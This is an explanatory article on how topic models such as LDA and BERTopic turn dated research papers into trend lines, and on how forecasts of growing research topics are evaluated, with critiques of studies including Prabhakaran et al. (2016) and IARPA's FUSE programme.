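# Tracking technology trends with topic models: what studies of research papers and news show about early signs of adoption

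## How a topic model produces a trend line, and how a forecast from it is scored

A topic model is a statistical method that finds recurring groups of words in a collection of documents, called the corpus, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The corpus may consist of research abstracts, newspaper articles, patents or social media posts. Because the documents are dated, the estimates can be combined into a trend line that shows how much of the corpus a subject took up each year. Researchers have drawn such lines for whole scientific fields since the early 2000s, and some of them have hoped to use the lines for forecasting. If a technology's line starts to rise in the research literature years before anyone can buy the technology, the line might serve as an early indicator, which is a measurement that is available before an outcome and improves the forecast of that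 outcome.

Whether it does depends on choices that are easy to overlook in a finished chart, beginning with how the analyst made the topics.

### Documents as mixtures of topics

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan brought to machine learning in 2003. LDA treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a probability distribution over words, meaning that each word in the vocabulary has a probability and the probabilities add up to one. In a genetics topic, "gene" and "dna" have high probabilities and "jury" has a tiny one. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, gives the example of an article in the journal *Science* about how many genes an organism needs to survive, which combines genetics, evolutionary biology and data analysis. A person could mark the words from each topic with a different highlighter,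 and LDA does this automatically.

A topic model treats each document as if an imaginary procedure had produced it. The procedure first draws a set of proportions for the document, say 70% battery chemistry, 20% vehicles and 10% public policy. For each word position, it then draws a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic's list. Nobody writes papers this way, and the procedure ignores word order. The software works backward from the actual words to estimate which topics and proportions would most plausibly have produced them. It approximates because an exact answer would require a sum over every possible assignment of every word to a topic, which is far too many to compute.

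*Finding scientific topics* (Griffiths and Steyvers, 2004) shows how to fit LDA with Gibbs sampling, a common approximation. The program first gives every word in the corpus a provisional topic. It then visits the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. The chance of drawing a given topic is proportional to the word's share of that topic elsewhere in the corpus, multiplied by the topic's current share of the document. The assignments settle after hundreds of passes.

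A topic model produces two tables. The numbers below are invented. The first table has a row for each topic and a column for each word in the vocabulary, though only four of the many thousands of words are shown here.

| | battery | electrode | vehicle | subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Topic 2 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Topic 3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

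The second has a row for each document and a column for each topic.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paper B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Paper C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

A paper's topic shares and each topic's word probabilities together help identify which topic an ambiguous word came from. In Paper A, "battery" comes from Topic 1 with probability 0.70 × 0.050 = 0.035 and from Topic 2 with probability 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001, so the word there almost certainly belongs to Topic 1. In Paper B, the same calculation gives 0.0050 for Topic 1 and 0.0043 for Topic 2, so the two are almost equally likely, because nearly everything else in that paper is about vehicles.

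Neither table names the topics. An analyst adds a label such as "battery chemistry" after looking at the top words, and some topics are hard to label. One topic that Griffiths and Steyvers found in research abstracts consisted of general scientific vocabulary that didn't point to any subject. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) found a topic made of French function words ("de", "le", "des") in a collection of computational linguistics papers.

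The analyst also fixes the number of topics in advance. Blei used 100 for 17,000 articles from *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*. Griffiths and Steyvers tried eight settings between 50 and 1,000 and found that 300 fitted their abstracts best, though they noted that the right number depends on other settings and on which words the analyst removes beforehand. The choice matters a great deal for tracking technology, since a new battery chemistry would be lost within "chemistry" in a model with 20 topics, but might get its own trend line or be split across several topics in a model with 1,000. Because the fitting involves random draws, a second run on the same documents can produce somewhat different topics.

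### From proportions to a trend line

The trend line comes from the second table. Hall and colleagues define a topic's strength in a year as the average of its proportions over that year's papers:

$$\hat p(z \mid y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{d\,:\,t_d = y} \hat p(z \mid d)$$

Here *z* is the topic, *y* is the year, *t_d* is the date of document *d*, and *C* is the number of papers in that year. If Papers A, B and C were the only papers from 2010, Topic 1 would have a topic share of (0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30 that year. Plotting the topic share for each year gives the trend line.

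Many studies instead plot the raw number of papers, which can move in the opposite direction from the share. Suppose 20 of a field's 1,000 papers in one year deal with a technology, and some years later 40 of 3,000 do. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.3% because the total number of papers in the field has tripled.

When a corpus is growing, a topic's paper count can rise or hold steady even if its share of papers barely changes or falls. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted keywords, rather than using a topic model, in 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. They describe reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, as growing steadily from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, a factor of 8.7. But the total number of papers at the conferences grew by a factor of 8.1, from 2,445 to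 19,800. Reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, so most of the increase in its paper count came from the growth of the conferences. They also report that the number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, has held roughly level since 2022. ACL itself grew from 1,651 papers to 4,547 over the next three years, so the topic's share must have dropped by well over half.

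Shares have a weakness too, because they depend on what enters the corpus, and a change in the collection looks just like a change in the field. Hall and colleagues saw applied research in computational linguistics rise around 1990 and traced the rise to a spike in speech recognition between 1989 and 1994. The archive included papers from a speech and language workshop that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded in those same years, and the spike ended when the workshop did. Shares also have to add up to one, so a surge in one topic lowers the shares of the others even if nobody has stopped working on them.

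### The founding studies

The first studies of this kind described past trends. Griffiths and Steyvers fitted their 300 topics to all 28,154 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from 1991 to 2001, then tested each topic for a straight-line trend. By a strict statistical standard, the shares of 54 topics rose and those of 50 fell. Climate change, gene knockout techniques and apoptosis (programmed cell death) rose most steeply, while sequencing and cloning fell most. As a check, they pointed to Nobel Prizes, such as the 2002 prize for work on apoptosis. This is reassuring about the topics, but a prize for long-established work is poor evidence that anyone could have recognized its importance early. They did hope to look ahead, suggesting that such measures might help in choosing targets for research funding.

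Plain LDA has no notion of time: it fits one word list per topic to the whole corpus. Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, let the lists drift. They divided the corpus into years and tied each topic's word weights in one year to its weights in the year before, plus random noise:

$$\beta_{t,k} \mid \beta_{t-1,k} \sim N(\beta_{t-1,k},\, \sigma^2 I)$$

In a dynamic topic model, each topic *k* has a set of word weights β for each year *t*, and σ² controls how much those weights can change from one year to the next. "Dynamic Topic Models" (Blei and Lafferty, 2006) fitted 20 topics to 30,000 articles from *Science*, 250 for each of 120 years. The leading words of one physics topic included "molecules" and "atoms" in the 1880s and "quantum" and "electron" by 2000, and the model treats it as the same topic throughout.

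Blei and Lafferty also tested how well their dynamic model predicted later articles. At five-year steps through the twentieth century, they fitted the model to everything published up to that point and measured how probable it made the words of the next year's articles. It beat two static models every time. This tested whether the model could predict vocabulary, but not whether it could predict which topics would grow. The number of topics was also fixed, so no new topic could appear, and Blei and Lafferty named the appearance and disappearance of topics as perhaps the most promising extension.

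Hall and colleagues rejected the dynamic model because it penalises large changes from one year to the next, and they wanted to see abrupt changes too. They instead fitted ordinary LDA to some 12,500 papers and computed the yearly averages afterwards. They selected the topics partly by hand, keeping 36 of the first 100, choosing seed words for ten more, and using the 46 as the starting point for a second run. The trend lines, which cover 1978 to 2006, show probabilistic methods taking off around 1988 and research on semantics declining steeply until about 2001. They then read the ten papers from 1988 with the most weight on the new statistical topics. Six dealt with speech or came from people who had published on speech recognition, which suggests that speech researchers brought the methods into the field. The study is a good history of the field's ideas, written about twenty years after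 the shift to statistical methods.

### Topics from embeddings

Newer studies often replace LDA with an embedding-based topic model, which turns each document into a vector with a neural network and treats clusters of vectors as topics. The best-known version is the one that Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, introduced. A pretrained language model converts each document into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings end up close together. A second program squeezes the lists into fewer dimensions, since distances mean little in very high ones, and a third finds dense clusters. Only then do words come in. BERTopic joins all documents of a cluster into one and scores each word by

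$$W_{t,c} = tf_{t,c}\cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{tf_t}\right)$$

where *tf* with two subscripts is the frequency of word *t* in cluster *c*, *tf* with one is its frequency across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Words that are common in the cluster and rare elsewhere score high and describe the topic.

Onah, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Dynamic Topic Modeling Algorithms* that BERTopic assigns each document to a single topic and sets aside those that fit nowhere as outliers. A paper half about batteries and half about vehicles therefore counts wholly toward one of them, which changes what the trend line measures. A topic's share also depends on whether the total includes outliers. If 20 of 1,000 papers belong to a topic and 300 are outliers, the share is 2.0% of all papers or 2.9% of the clustered ones. If the outlier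 rate changes over the years, the second figure changes with it.

Unlike Blei and Lafferty's model, BERTopic first clusters the whole corpus ignoring dates, then recomputes each topic's descriptive words for each period. In Grootendorst's example, documents in a topic about cars would mention "Tesla" and "self-driving" in 2020 but not in 1990.

BERTopic, the newer method, tends to score higher than LDA on the usual measures of topic quality. One of these is coherence, which measures whether a topic's leading words occur together in documents more often than expected by chance. Grootendorst measured coherence of 0.166 for BERTopic and 0.058 for LDA on a standard set of newsgroup posts. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) reports a much wider gap, 0.772 against 0.028, on research papers about Arabic language processing. Onah and colleagues, who compared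 four methods on tweets about COVID-19, also prefer BERTopic for topic quality but stress that the best choice depends on the goal. Grootendorst warns that such scores are stand-ins for a subjective judgement. They also don't measure forecasting ability, and coherent topics may have no predictive value.

### Papers, attention and use

A rising line in a corpus of research papers means that researchers are writing more about something. That is one of three outcomes a study might predict, and the easiest, because the data for the predictor and the outcome come from the same place. The second is attention, meaning how much people write about or search for a technology, whether or not anyone uses it. The third is adoption, meaning actual use as recorded in sales, ownership, jobs or surveys. Journals and newspapers could cover hydrogen cars heavily for a decade with hardly any on the road. A study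 that predicts next year's papers from this year's has not yet shown anything about use, even if its title refers to "emerging technologies".

Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people take up the technology, then many do quickly, and then the curve flattens because most of those who want it have it. The textbook form is the logistic curve. With a typical steepness, readings taken every two years might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of eventual users. A forecaster who sees 27% and expects the last step's growth rate to repeat will predict 61% for the next reading, which turns out to be 50%. Repeating the method at the next two readings gives forecasts of 93% and 107%, when the actual figures are 73% and 88%. Extrapolation works tolerably well early on and is least accurate where the curve starts to flatten.

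The early part of the curve is harder to interpret because the percentages above refer to eventual users, and in the early years nobody knows how many there will be. A technology that will reach every household can look the same for years as one that will stall among enthusiasts, so an early indicator is useful if it can tell them apart.

### Precision, recall and the forecast to beat

When a method flags topics as about to surge, precision is the share of flagged topics that did surge, and recall is the share of surging topics that the method had flagged. Khanbayov and Kurban, for example, flagged a keyword if it had first reached three papers a year within the past three years, had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, had appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and stood between 5 and 300 papers a year. They applied these rules to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted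 a topic as having "exploded" if its yearly papers reached three times the 2022 level by 2025.

| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Precision is 19 out of 71 (27%), and recall is 19 out of 30 (63%). Neither figure means much alone, because flagging all 223 topics would give perfect recall with a precision equal to the base rate of 13.5%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because the flags were right in 160 of 223 cases (72%), but a forecaster who never flagged anything would have been right in 87%.

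The base rate is what random picking would achieve, so a forecast that doubles it should also be compared with a harder test, the momentum baseline, which simply predicts that topics that have been growing will keep growing. If ten of 100 topics will double their share, and an indicator flags 20 topics and gets six right, its precision is 30%, against 10% for chance. But if picking the 20 topics that grew fastest last year gets five right, the indicator has made only one more correct pick than the baseline. Recent growth is one of the four conditions in Khanbayov and Kurban's rules, so momentum may account for part of their 27%, and a comparison with the base rate can't show how much.

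The threefold rule for success depends on the field's growth, though they present it as independent. It uses raw counts, and the five conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. A topic that kept the same share would therefore have grown 2.3-fold, and one whose share rose by a third would have counted as having "exploded".

### Look-ahead bias

Almost every test of this kind is a backtest, in which the researcher makes a forecast as if from some past date and checks it against what has happened since. Backtests are open to look-ahead bias, the error of letting information from after the forecast date into the model or the data. This error makes a method look better than it could have been at the time, and it can enter text analysis in several ways.

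First, the topics themselves can draw on later papers. Hall and colleagues' line for probabilistic models starts to climb around 1988, but the topic's word list was learned from papers up to 2006. An analyst in 1988 would have had a handful of odd papers and no such topic to put them in. This is harmless when the line is used to describe history, but using it to claim that the rise was visible in 1988 would be cheating, even if unintentional. BERTopic carries the same risk when it clusters the whole corpus before splitting it by date.

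Smoothing can also leak later data into a trend line. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a work on language models in financial markets, lists the centred moving average as a source of leakage. If a topic's share is 1% in 2009, 1% in 2010 and 4% in 2011, the centred three-year average for 2010, which includes 2011, is 2%, so the chart shows a rise a year before it happened.

The choice of cases can also bias a forecast's score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write questions about the past already know what became important. A study that asks whether deep learning was detectable in 2010 starts with a technology known to have succeeded and leaves out those that looked just as promising but failed. This problem slightly affects Khanbayov and Kurban's result. They fixed their thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, which is good practice, but they used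 five historical surges to guide their choice of criteria, and two of those, large language models and a graphics technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, took off during the test years.

The standard way to keep later information out of a forecast is to fit everything on the past, test on the future, and move the dividing date forward step by step, as Blei and Lafferty did in 2006. Pretrained language models make this harder because their training text may come from after the dividing date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking a model whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on later text may reproduce the answer from that text. Leakage from an embedding model can be harder to notice. It may place papers from 2012 close together because writers in 2020 treated them as one subject. Removing later papers from the corpus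 does not help, since the model has already been trained on later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) argues that this leakage cannot be repaired after training, and so trains twelve small language models from scratch, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. LDA has poor coherence scores, but it learns only from the documents it is fitted to, so a model fitted to papers up to 2012 contains no information from later years.

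## Predicting which research topics grow from the role they play in abstracts

Topic shares measure how much of a literature deals with a subject, but not the role the subject plays in each paper. Researchers may study stem cells, use them as a tool for studying something else, or mention them as background that readers already know. In *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics*, Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) tested whether a topic's role helps predict its growth or decline. They suspected that topics change roles as they age. A topic that researchers once used as a method but now mention mainly as background may have matured and be about to lose popularity.

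### Giving each topic a role

They took abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. Of these, 2.4 million came from four fields: biochemistry and molecular biology (850,394), applied physics (558,934), physical chemistry (533,871) and neuroscience (477,197). They fitted LDA with 500 topics in each field. They had also tried 100 and 1,000 topics, but after reading the topics they judged that 500 best matched the level at which intellectual movements happen.

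Prabhakaran and colleagues needed a program that could label each sentence of an abstract with its role. Some authors divide their abstracts with headings such as "OBJECTIVE" and "RESULTS", so the team searched for capitalised phrases followed by a colon and found 2,074 different labels. They sorted the 100 most common by hand into seven roles: background, objective, data, design (the experimental set-up), method, result and conclusion. This gave them 83,559 labelled abstracts, and they used 58,600 of these to train a conditional random field, a model that labels all the sentences of an abstract together and so can learn that results usually follow methods. The model used each sentence's position, its words and verb forms, and how concrete its vocabulary was.

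The program correctly labelled 86.6% of sentences in 12,628 abstracts held back for testing. It did best on results and conclusions and worst on design. Headings are more common in medical journals than in physics journals, so the program may have made more mistakes on the applied physics abstracts.

The last step combines the labels with the topics. In abstract *a*, the weight of topic *t* in role *l* is proportional to a sum over the words in sentences with that label:

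$$\theta_{l,t}(a) \propto \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{sentences labelled } l} \phi_{t,w}$$

Here φ is the probability of word *w* in topic *t*, from the first of the two tables that a topic model produces. With the invented numbers from the previous section, a method sentence containing "battery" and "electrode" adds 0.050 + 0.030 = 0.080 to battery chemistry and 0.005 to vehicles. A result sentence containing "vehicle" adds 0.004 to battery chemistry and 0.060 to vehicles. In that paper, battery chemistry is mostly a method and vehicles are mostly a result. Across all papers in a period, the weights give each topic a role mix, such as 30% method, 25% result and so on.

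### Growing, declining and flat topics

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured a topic's popularity each year as the fraction of the field's articles in which the topic appeared in at least one role. Using a fraction adjusts for the field's growth, though one article can count toward several topics.

Prabhakaran and colleagues clustered topics by the shape of their curves over time, whatever their height, because comparing only the first and last years can miss a rise and fall in between. In *FutureLens* (2026), which tracks topics in research papers, one LDA topic declined only slightly between the first year and the last, but the slope across all the years was more clearly negative. Prabhakaran and colleagues asked for three clusters in each field and got one that rose, one that fell and one that stayed roughly level. In physical chemistry, 44 topics grew, 127 declined and 329 were flat.

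They then excluded the flat topics because the task was to tell growing topics from declining ones. In physical chemistry, this left 171 of the 500 topics.

### The results and the weights

For the main test, the classifier used only the first five years of data on each topic's roles. Its fourteen inputs were the percentage of the topic's use in each of the seven roles and the average yearly change in each percentage. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into the probability that the topic belongs to the growing group.

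The classifier was right for 72.1% of topics, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the larger group. It reached 71.0% using only the percentages and 60.4% using only the changes, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the role a topic had in the early 1990s, and little from how that role was changing. This slightly weakens the evidence for a life cycle. Some topics, such as laboratory techniques, are methods by nature, and the classifier may have learned only that techniques were growing in these fields during these two decades, rather than how topics age.

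The weights from this test were as follows. A positive weight counts toward growth.

| Role | Weight on percentage | Weight on yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Background | −1.21 | 2.05 |
| Objective | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Data | 6.38 | 2.20 |
| Design | 1.21 | −1.08 |
| Method | 3.82 | −1.63 |
| Result | −8.65 | −0.26 |
| Conclusion | 1.67 | −1.27 |

The result role has the largest weight, and it is negative. If the percentages enter as fractions of one, moving ten percentage points of a topic's use from result to method raises the total by 0.1 × (3.82 + 8.65) ≈ 1.25, which multiplies the odds of growth by about 3.5. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that topics which appear mainly as results are at the peak of their popularity and likely to decline, while topics that serve as data, design or method are already in active use but still have room to grow. They admit this is somewhat counterintuitive,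 since one might expect the topics now producing results to be the cutting edge. For research funding, they conclude that the most promising topics are those that researchers are using as methods.

Their discussion covers only the first column. In the second, other things equal, a topic that was becoming more of a method was less likely to grow, and one that was becoming more of a background topic was more likely to. That is the opposite of the shift they had described as a sign of maturity. Weights on correlated inputs are hard to interpret one by one, and changes in role had little predictive power, so this doesn't refute the life cycle. But the support for it comes more from comparing different topics than from following individual topics over time.

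### How much better than a simple guess?

Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which the classifier saw the role mix from both the first and the last five years. They broke down these results by field.

| | Larger group | Classifier | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 56.3% | 81.0% | 24.7 |
| Applied physics | 81.6% | 83.3% | 1.7 |
| Physical chemistry | 74.3% | 81.9% | 7.6 |
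| Neuroscience | 56.6% | 74.8% | 18.2 |
| All four | 56.1% | 74.2% | 18.1 |

The gain is large in the two biological fields but almost zero in applied physics, even though the classifier had information from the end of the period.

In the bottom row, the baseline for all four fields together is 56.1%, which is oddly lower than the baseline for any single field. If the combined set simply pools the four fields, this can happen only if most topics grow in some fields and most decline in the others. Guessing the more common outcome in each field would then be right much more often than 56.1% of the time, and about 67% of the time if each field had the same number of topics. The classifier was not given the field, but it may have inferred it, since physicists and biologists write different sorts of abstracts. This could explain part of the increase from 56.1% to 72.1%, but the five-year test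 has no breakdown by field to check it against.

Leaving out the flat topics also makes the task easier than a real forecast, because nobody in 1995 knew which topics would stay flat. Suppose a classifier in physical chemistry correctly labels 72% of the growing topics and 72% of the declining ones, and splits the flat ones evenly because its training data included none. It would label about 232 topics as growing, of which 32 would grow, giving a precision of 14% against a base rate of 9%.

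The most important missing comparison is with a momentum baseline, which would predict whether a topic grows from its past growth alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared their classifier only with random guessing and with always guessing the larger group. But they labeled topics as growing or declining based on the whole curve from 1991 to 2010, which includes the five years that the classifier saw, so part of the outcome was already visible in the trend by the end of 1995. Past growth is easy to include, and *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018) includes it among the predictors of growth for topics in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

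*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strong such a baseline can be. It tested how well simple methods forecast year-to-year changes in the shares of 202 AI topics. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line gave forecasts that correlated with the actual changes at 0.52. Counting citations to a topic's earlier papers did better, at 0.61. Both methods were much worse at predicting the size of the changes, as measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than giving every topic the true average, and negative for anything worse. The straight line scored 0.15 and the citation method −2.37. But a classifier can separate growing topics from declining ones without predicting the size of the changes. The field and time span differ from those of the 2016 study, so the figures don't carry over, but momentum would probably have improved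 on a guess of 56.1%.

The test also has look-ahead bias, because it used later information in two places. The topics came from all twenty years of abstracts, so the classifier judged the stem cell topic on its use in 1991–1995 with a word list drawn largely from papers published after 1995. The classifier learned its weights from topics whose curves ran to 2010. A forecaster in 1995 would have had to learn them from data from the 1970s and 1980s, and the weights might have been different. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a held-out test set for the sentence labels, but none for the growth forecasts.

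Finally, the study measures its outcome only as a share of publications. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest adding grants and patents to follow topics toward commercial use, but they did not do so. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Daniel McFarland of the 2016 team, also used only publications. It followed 56,540 new terms through the Web of Science and found that terms spread further when many unconnected authors took them up and used them consistently. The paper calls this spread "adoption", but measures it by the number of articles that contained the term in the following year. The count for "smartphone", for example, shows how many articles mentioned smartphones, not how many people had one.

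### Concepts instead of topics

Two years after the original study, Yu, Pan and colleagues applied the same idea to concepts, which are more specific than topics, in *Predicting Concept-based Research Trends with Rhetorical Framing*. A topic about support vector machines, a machine learning technique, may mix the algorithm with its applications and with other methods built on it. They therefore extracted key phrases from 36,929 computational linguistics papers published between 1965 and 2017, and merged phrases that appeared in similar contexts and with citations to the same papers. This left 4,557 concepts, one of which combined "inter-annotator agreement" with "kappa statistic", a common measure of that agreement.

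With the same seven roles and the same kind of classifier, accuracy was 74.3% for concepts and 72.0% for topics. Adding the recent trends of the seven most closely related concepts raised accuracy to 81.2%.

Yu and colleagues set a different task from the 2016 study, so their better numbers don't replicate its result. They put the papers in order of date and cut them into 369 slices of about 100 papers each. The classifier predicted whether a concept's share would rise, fall or stay the same in the next slice. There were seven slices a year on average, and many more in the later years, when the field published far more. The forecasts therefore covered weeks or months, compared with fifteen years in the 2016 study.

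In slices this small, changes in a concept's count are mostly due to chance. A concept that occurs in one paper out of 200 will be missing from about 60% of the slices even if its popularity never changes. When it does appear, its count will most likely fall to zero in the next slice, and when it is missing, its count cannot fall. A missing concept also has no role mix in that slice, so a classifier can learn this pattern from the role data without learning anything about research trends. This may be why changes in role did so well on their own in this study, at 70.1%, when they had been the weak part of the original.

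Yu and colleagues also chose a random 25% of about 1.7 million cases for testing, so the classifier trained on data from later periods for the same concepts it was tested on. They did not report how well always predicting the most common class would score. The result suggests that concepts work about as well as topics for this purpose, but it adds little to the evidence that roles predict growth over years.

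### Reviews as a sign of decline

Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023), in *What's next*, took a different approach and tested it better. They chose 125 topics by hand, mostly from the life sciences, and used PubMed searches to count the papers on each. They divided each count by the total for the year and forecast this share five years ahead. Their inputs included a topic's past popularity, its age, the number of patents and the review ratio, which is the number of review articles on the topic in a year divided by the number of original research articles.

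They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, moving the dividing date forward through 30 splits. Their main model used boosted decision trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One version also used an embedding of the topic's name from a pretrained language model. The scores below are R².

| | Popularity in five years | Percentage change over five years |
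|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the topic's own past | 0.973 | 0.004 |
| Linear model | 0.974 | 0.03 |
| Boosted trees | 0.981 | 0.306 |
| Boosted trees with name embedding | 0.991 | 0.447 |

High scores in the first column mean little because large topics stay large and small ones stay small, so a topic's old value alone explains 97% of the variation. The second column is a better test because it shows how well the models predict a topic's change. The baseline there, a form of momentum baseline, predicts each change from the previous one and explains almost none of the variation. The trees did clearly better. For the typical topic, the best model's forecast was off by 15 percentage points, against 83 for the baseline. The best model still left more than half of the variation unexplained, and its average error of 48 points shows that some forecasts were far off.

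The forecasts correctly predicted whether a topic would rise or fall 88% of the time. Always predicting a rise would have been right 70% of the time, partly because of how Ofer and colleagues chose the topics. Their list included entries from Wikipedia's page on emerging biomedical technologies, and they acknowledge that they probably missed topics that had faded into obscurity. Splitting the data by date doesn't remove this bias, because a forecaster in 1995 would not have known to include CRISPR gene editing and would have included some promising techniques that are now forgotten.

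The name embedding is another possible leak, as Ofer and colleagues acknowledge, because its language model was trained on text written long after most of the forecast dates. The score of 0.306 without the embedding is therefore safer to rely on. When they tested the models on topics left out of training, the embedding made the popularity forecasts worse, lowering R² from 0.86 to 0.748. Both scores are below the 0.973 achieved using a topic's own past in the main test, though the two tests used different splits. The result on left-out topics is more discouraging for anyone hoping to spot new technologies, because those technologies won't be in the training data.

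The review ratio was among the inputs that contributed most to the forecasts. Declining topics had an excess of reviews, while fast-growing ones had relatively few. Ofer and colleagues think reviews tend to appear once a field has matured, and they see a match with the 2016 finding that result topics decline and method topics grow. The two findings are consistent and come from different measurements. But Ofer and colleagues don't report a score for a model without the review ratio, so it isn't clear how much the ratio improves accuracy beyond a topic's past popularity and the other inputs.

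Reviews might also contribute to the decline. According to Social Science Space's *Does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations* (2021), the median article receives 38% fewer citations over the rest of its life after a single review cites it, although a small minority of articles gain citations. However, fewer citations to old papers need not mean fewer new papers on the topic.

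The review ratio is hard to use in practice because it has been rising for reasons unrelated to any topic's age. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) examined almost 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024 and found that reviews made up a growing share of output in most fields. It cites an earlier count for PubMed, in which systematic reviews and meta-analyses increased more than 25-fold between 1986 and 2014, while original research papers increased by a little over 50%. It also found more signs of AI-generated wording in reviews than in other papers in 2024. A young topic today may therefore have the same review ratio as a mature topic from the 1990s, so a forecaster would have to compare each topic with others from the same year and field.

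## Forecasting exceptional growth across 100,000 research communities

Ofer and colleagues chose their 125 topics by hand. An alternative is to divide all of science into small areas and make a forecast for each one. A US intelligence agency began funding work on large-scale forecasts in 2011, and a method that grew out of that work went into a public tool at Georgetown University.

### The FUSE programme

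The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme from 2011 to 2017. IARPA wanted software that could scan papers and patents in English and Chinese, then alert analysts to emerging technical fields two to five years ahead.

The main difficulty was defining emergence in a way that anyone could score. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) gives an insider's account of the attempts, since Dewey Murdick was FUSE's founding manager. Some tests ranked groups of documents and compared the ranking with expert opinion, while others ranked technical terms and compared the ranking with how often people later used them. Small counts distorted the growth rates, because a term that goes from two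 papers to six has tripled, just like one that goes from 200 to 600. The results also depended on the threshold researchers chose for emergence, and information from after the forecast date leaked into the training data.

*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes ARBITER, one of the FUSE systems, which they built at the defence company BAE Systems. ARBITER computed more than 200 indicators for each technical term. Some were counts of the inventors and companies using the term, and others were based on the wording around it, such as whether patents described the thing as something people used or as a component of something else. A Bayesian network, which updates the probability of an outcome as evidence comes in, combined 30 to 50 of these indicators to forecast whether the term's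 use in patents would rise significantly over three years.

For Chinese patents, recall was 47% and precision was 61%. For English patents, the figures were 49% and 52%. The paper calls both recall, but the second is evidently precision. Babko-Malaya and colleagues think precision was higher in Chinese because more of the Chinese terms were rising. They don't report what share of terms rose in either language, so it isn't clear how much better ARBITER did than picking terms at random.

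In computer science patents, much of the signal for a term's later growth was momentum. Measures of the term's past use had correlations of about 0.5 with its later growth. With past use controlled for, none of the other indicators tested had a correlation above 0.2. The best of these counted statements that a technology was useful or in use, while an inventor's citation record had a slightly negative correlation. Several weak indicators can still be useful in combination.

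The forecast for "quantum computing" shows the limits of relying on patents. With data up to 2007, ARBITER forecast that use of the term would stay flat or decline by 2010. Babko-Malaya and colleagues found this unsurprising because patents had rarely used the term. Among their ten examples, "RFID antenna", a component of radio tags that was already spreading, had the highest forecast.

### A standard borrowed from weather forecasting

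After consulting potential users, FUSE set a minimum standard for systems that predict which terms will become prominent. According to an earlier version of the 2020 study by Klavans and colleagues, at least 33% of the terms at the top of a system's list should become prominent, and the list should contain at least 50% of all the terms that do.

The two requirements combine into the Critical Success Index (CSI), which weather forecasters use for rare events:

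$$\text{CSI} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

TP (true positives) is the number of flagged cases that came true, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) is the number of missed cases. Suppose 100 research areas are going to surge. With 50% recall, the system finds 50 and misses 50. With a precision of one third, it flags 150 areas to find those 50, so 100 are false alarms. The CSI is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%.

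Klavans and colleagues give the same figures for three-day forecasts of major storms. About a third of warnings prove correct, and about half of the storms come without a warning. The comparison helps explain the standard, but it doesn't show that a forecast this accurate is useful for planning research.

The CSI ignores areas correctly left unflagged, so a forecaster who never flags anything scores zero. But a high CSI is easier to get when surges are common, which matters when comparing fields.

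Murdick and Klavans (2026) report in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* that no FUSE team fully met the programme's accuracy requirements while it was running.

### Communities built from citations

Klavans and colleagues made forecasts for groups of papers rather than for terms. They followed the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that research advances in communities of perhaps a hundred people working on a shared problem, and that citations could reveal these communities. They therefore used a clustering program to group papers that cite one another. They used text only for papers that were added later and had no reference list.

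They made two maps from Scopus, a large database of research literature. They built the first from papers published from 1996 to 2012, then added papers up to 2017, placing each in the community it cited most. That map has 38.7 million papers in 91,726 communities. The second map, built with a newer clustering program, has 43.3 million papers up to 2018 in 104,677 communities. On both maps, the average community has a little over 400 papers spread over about two decades.

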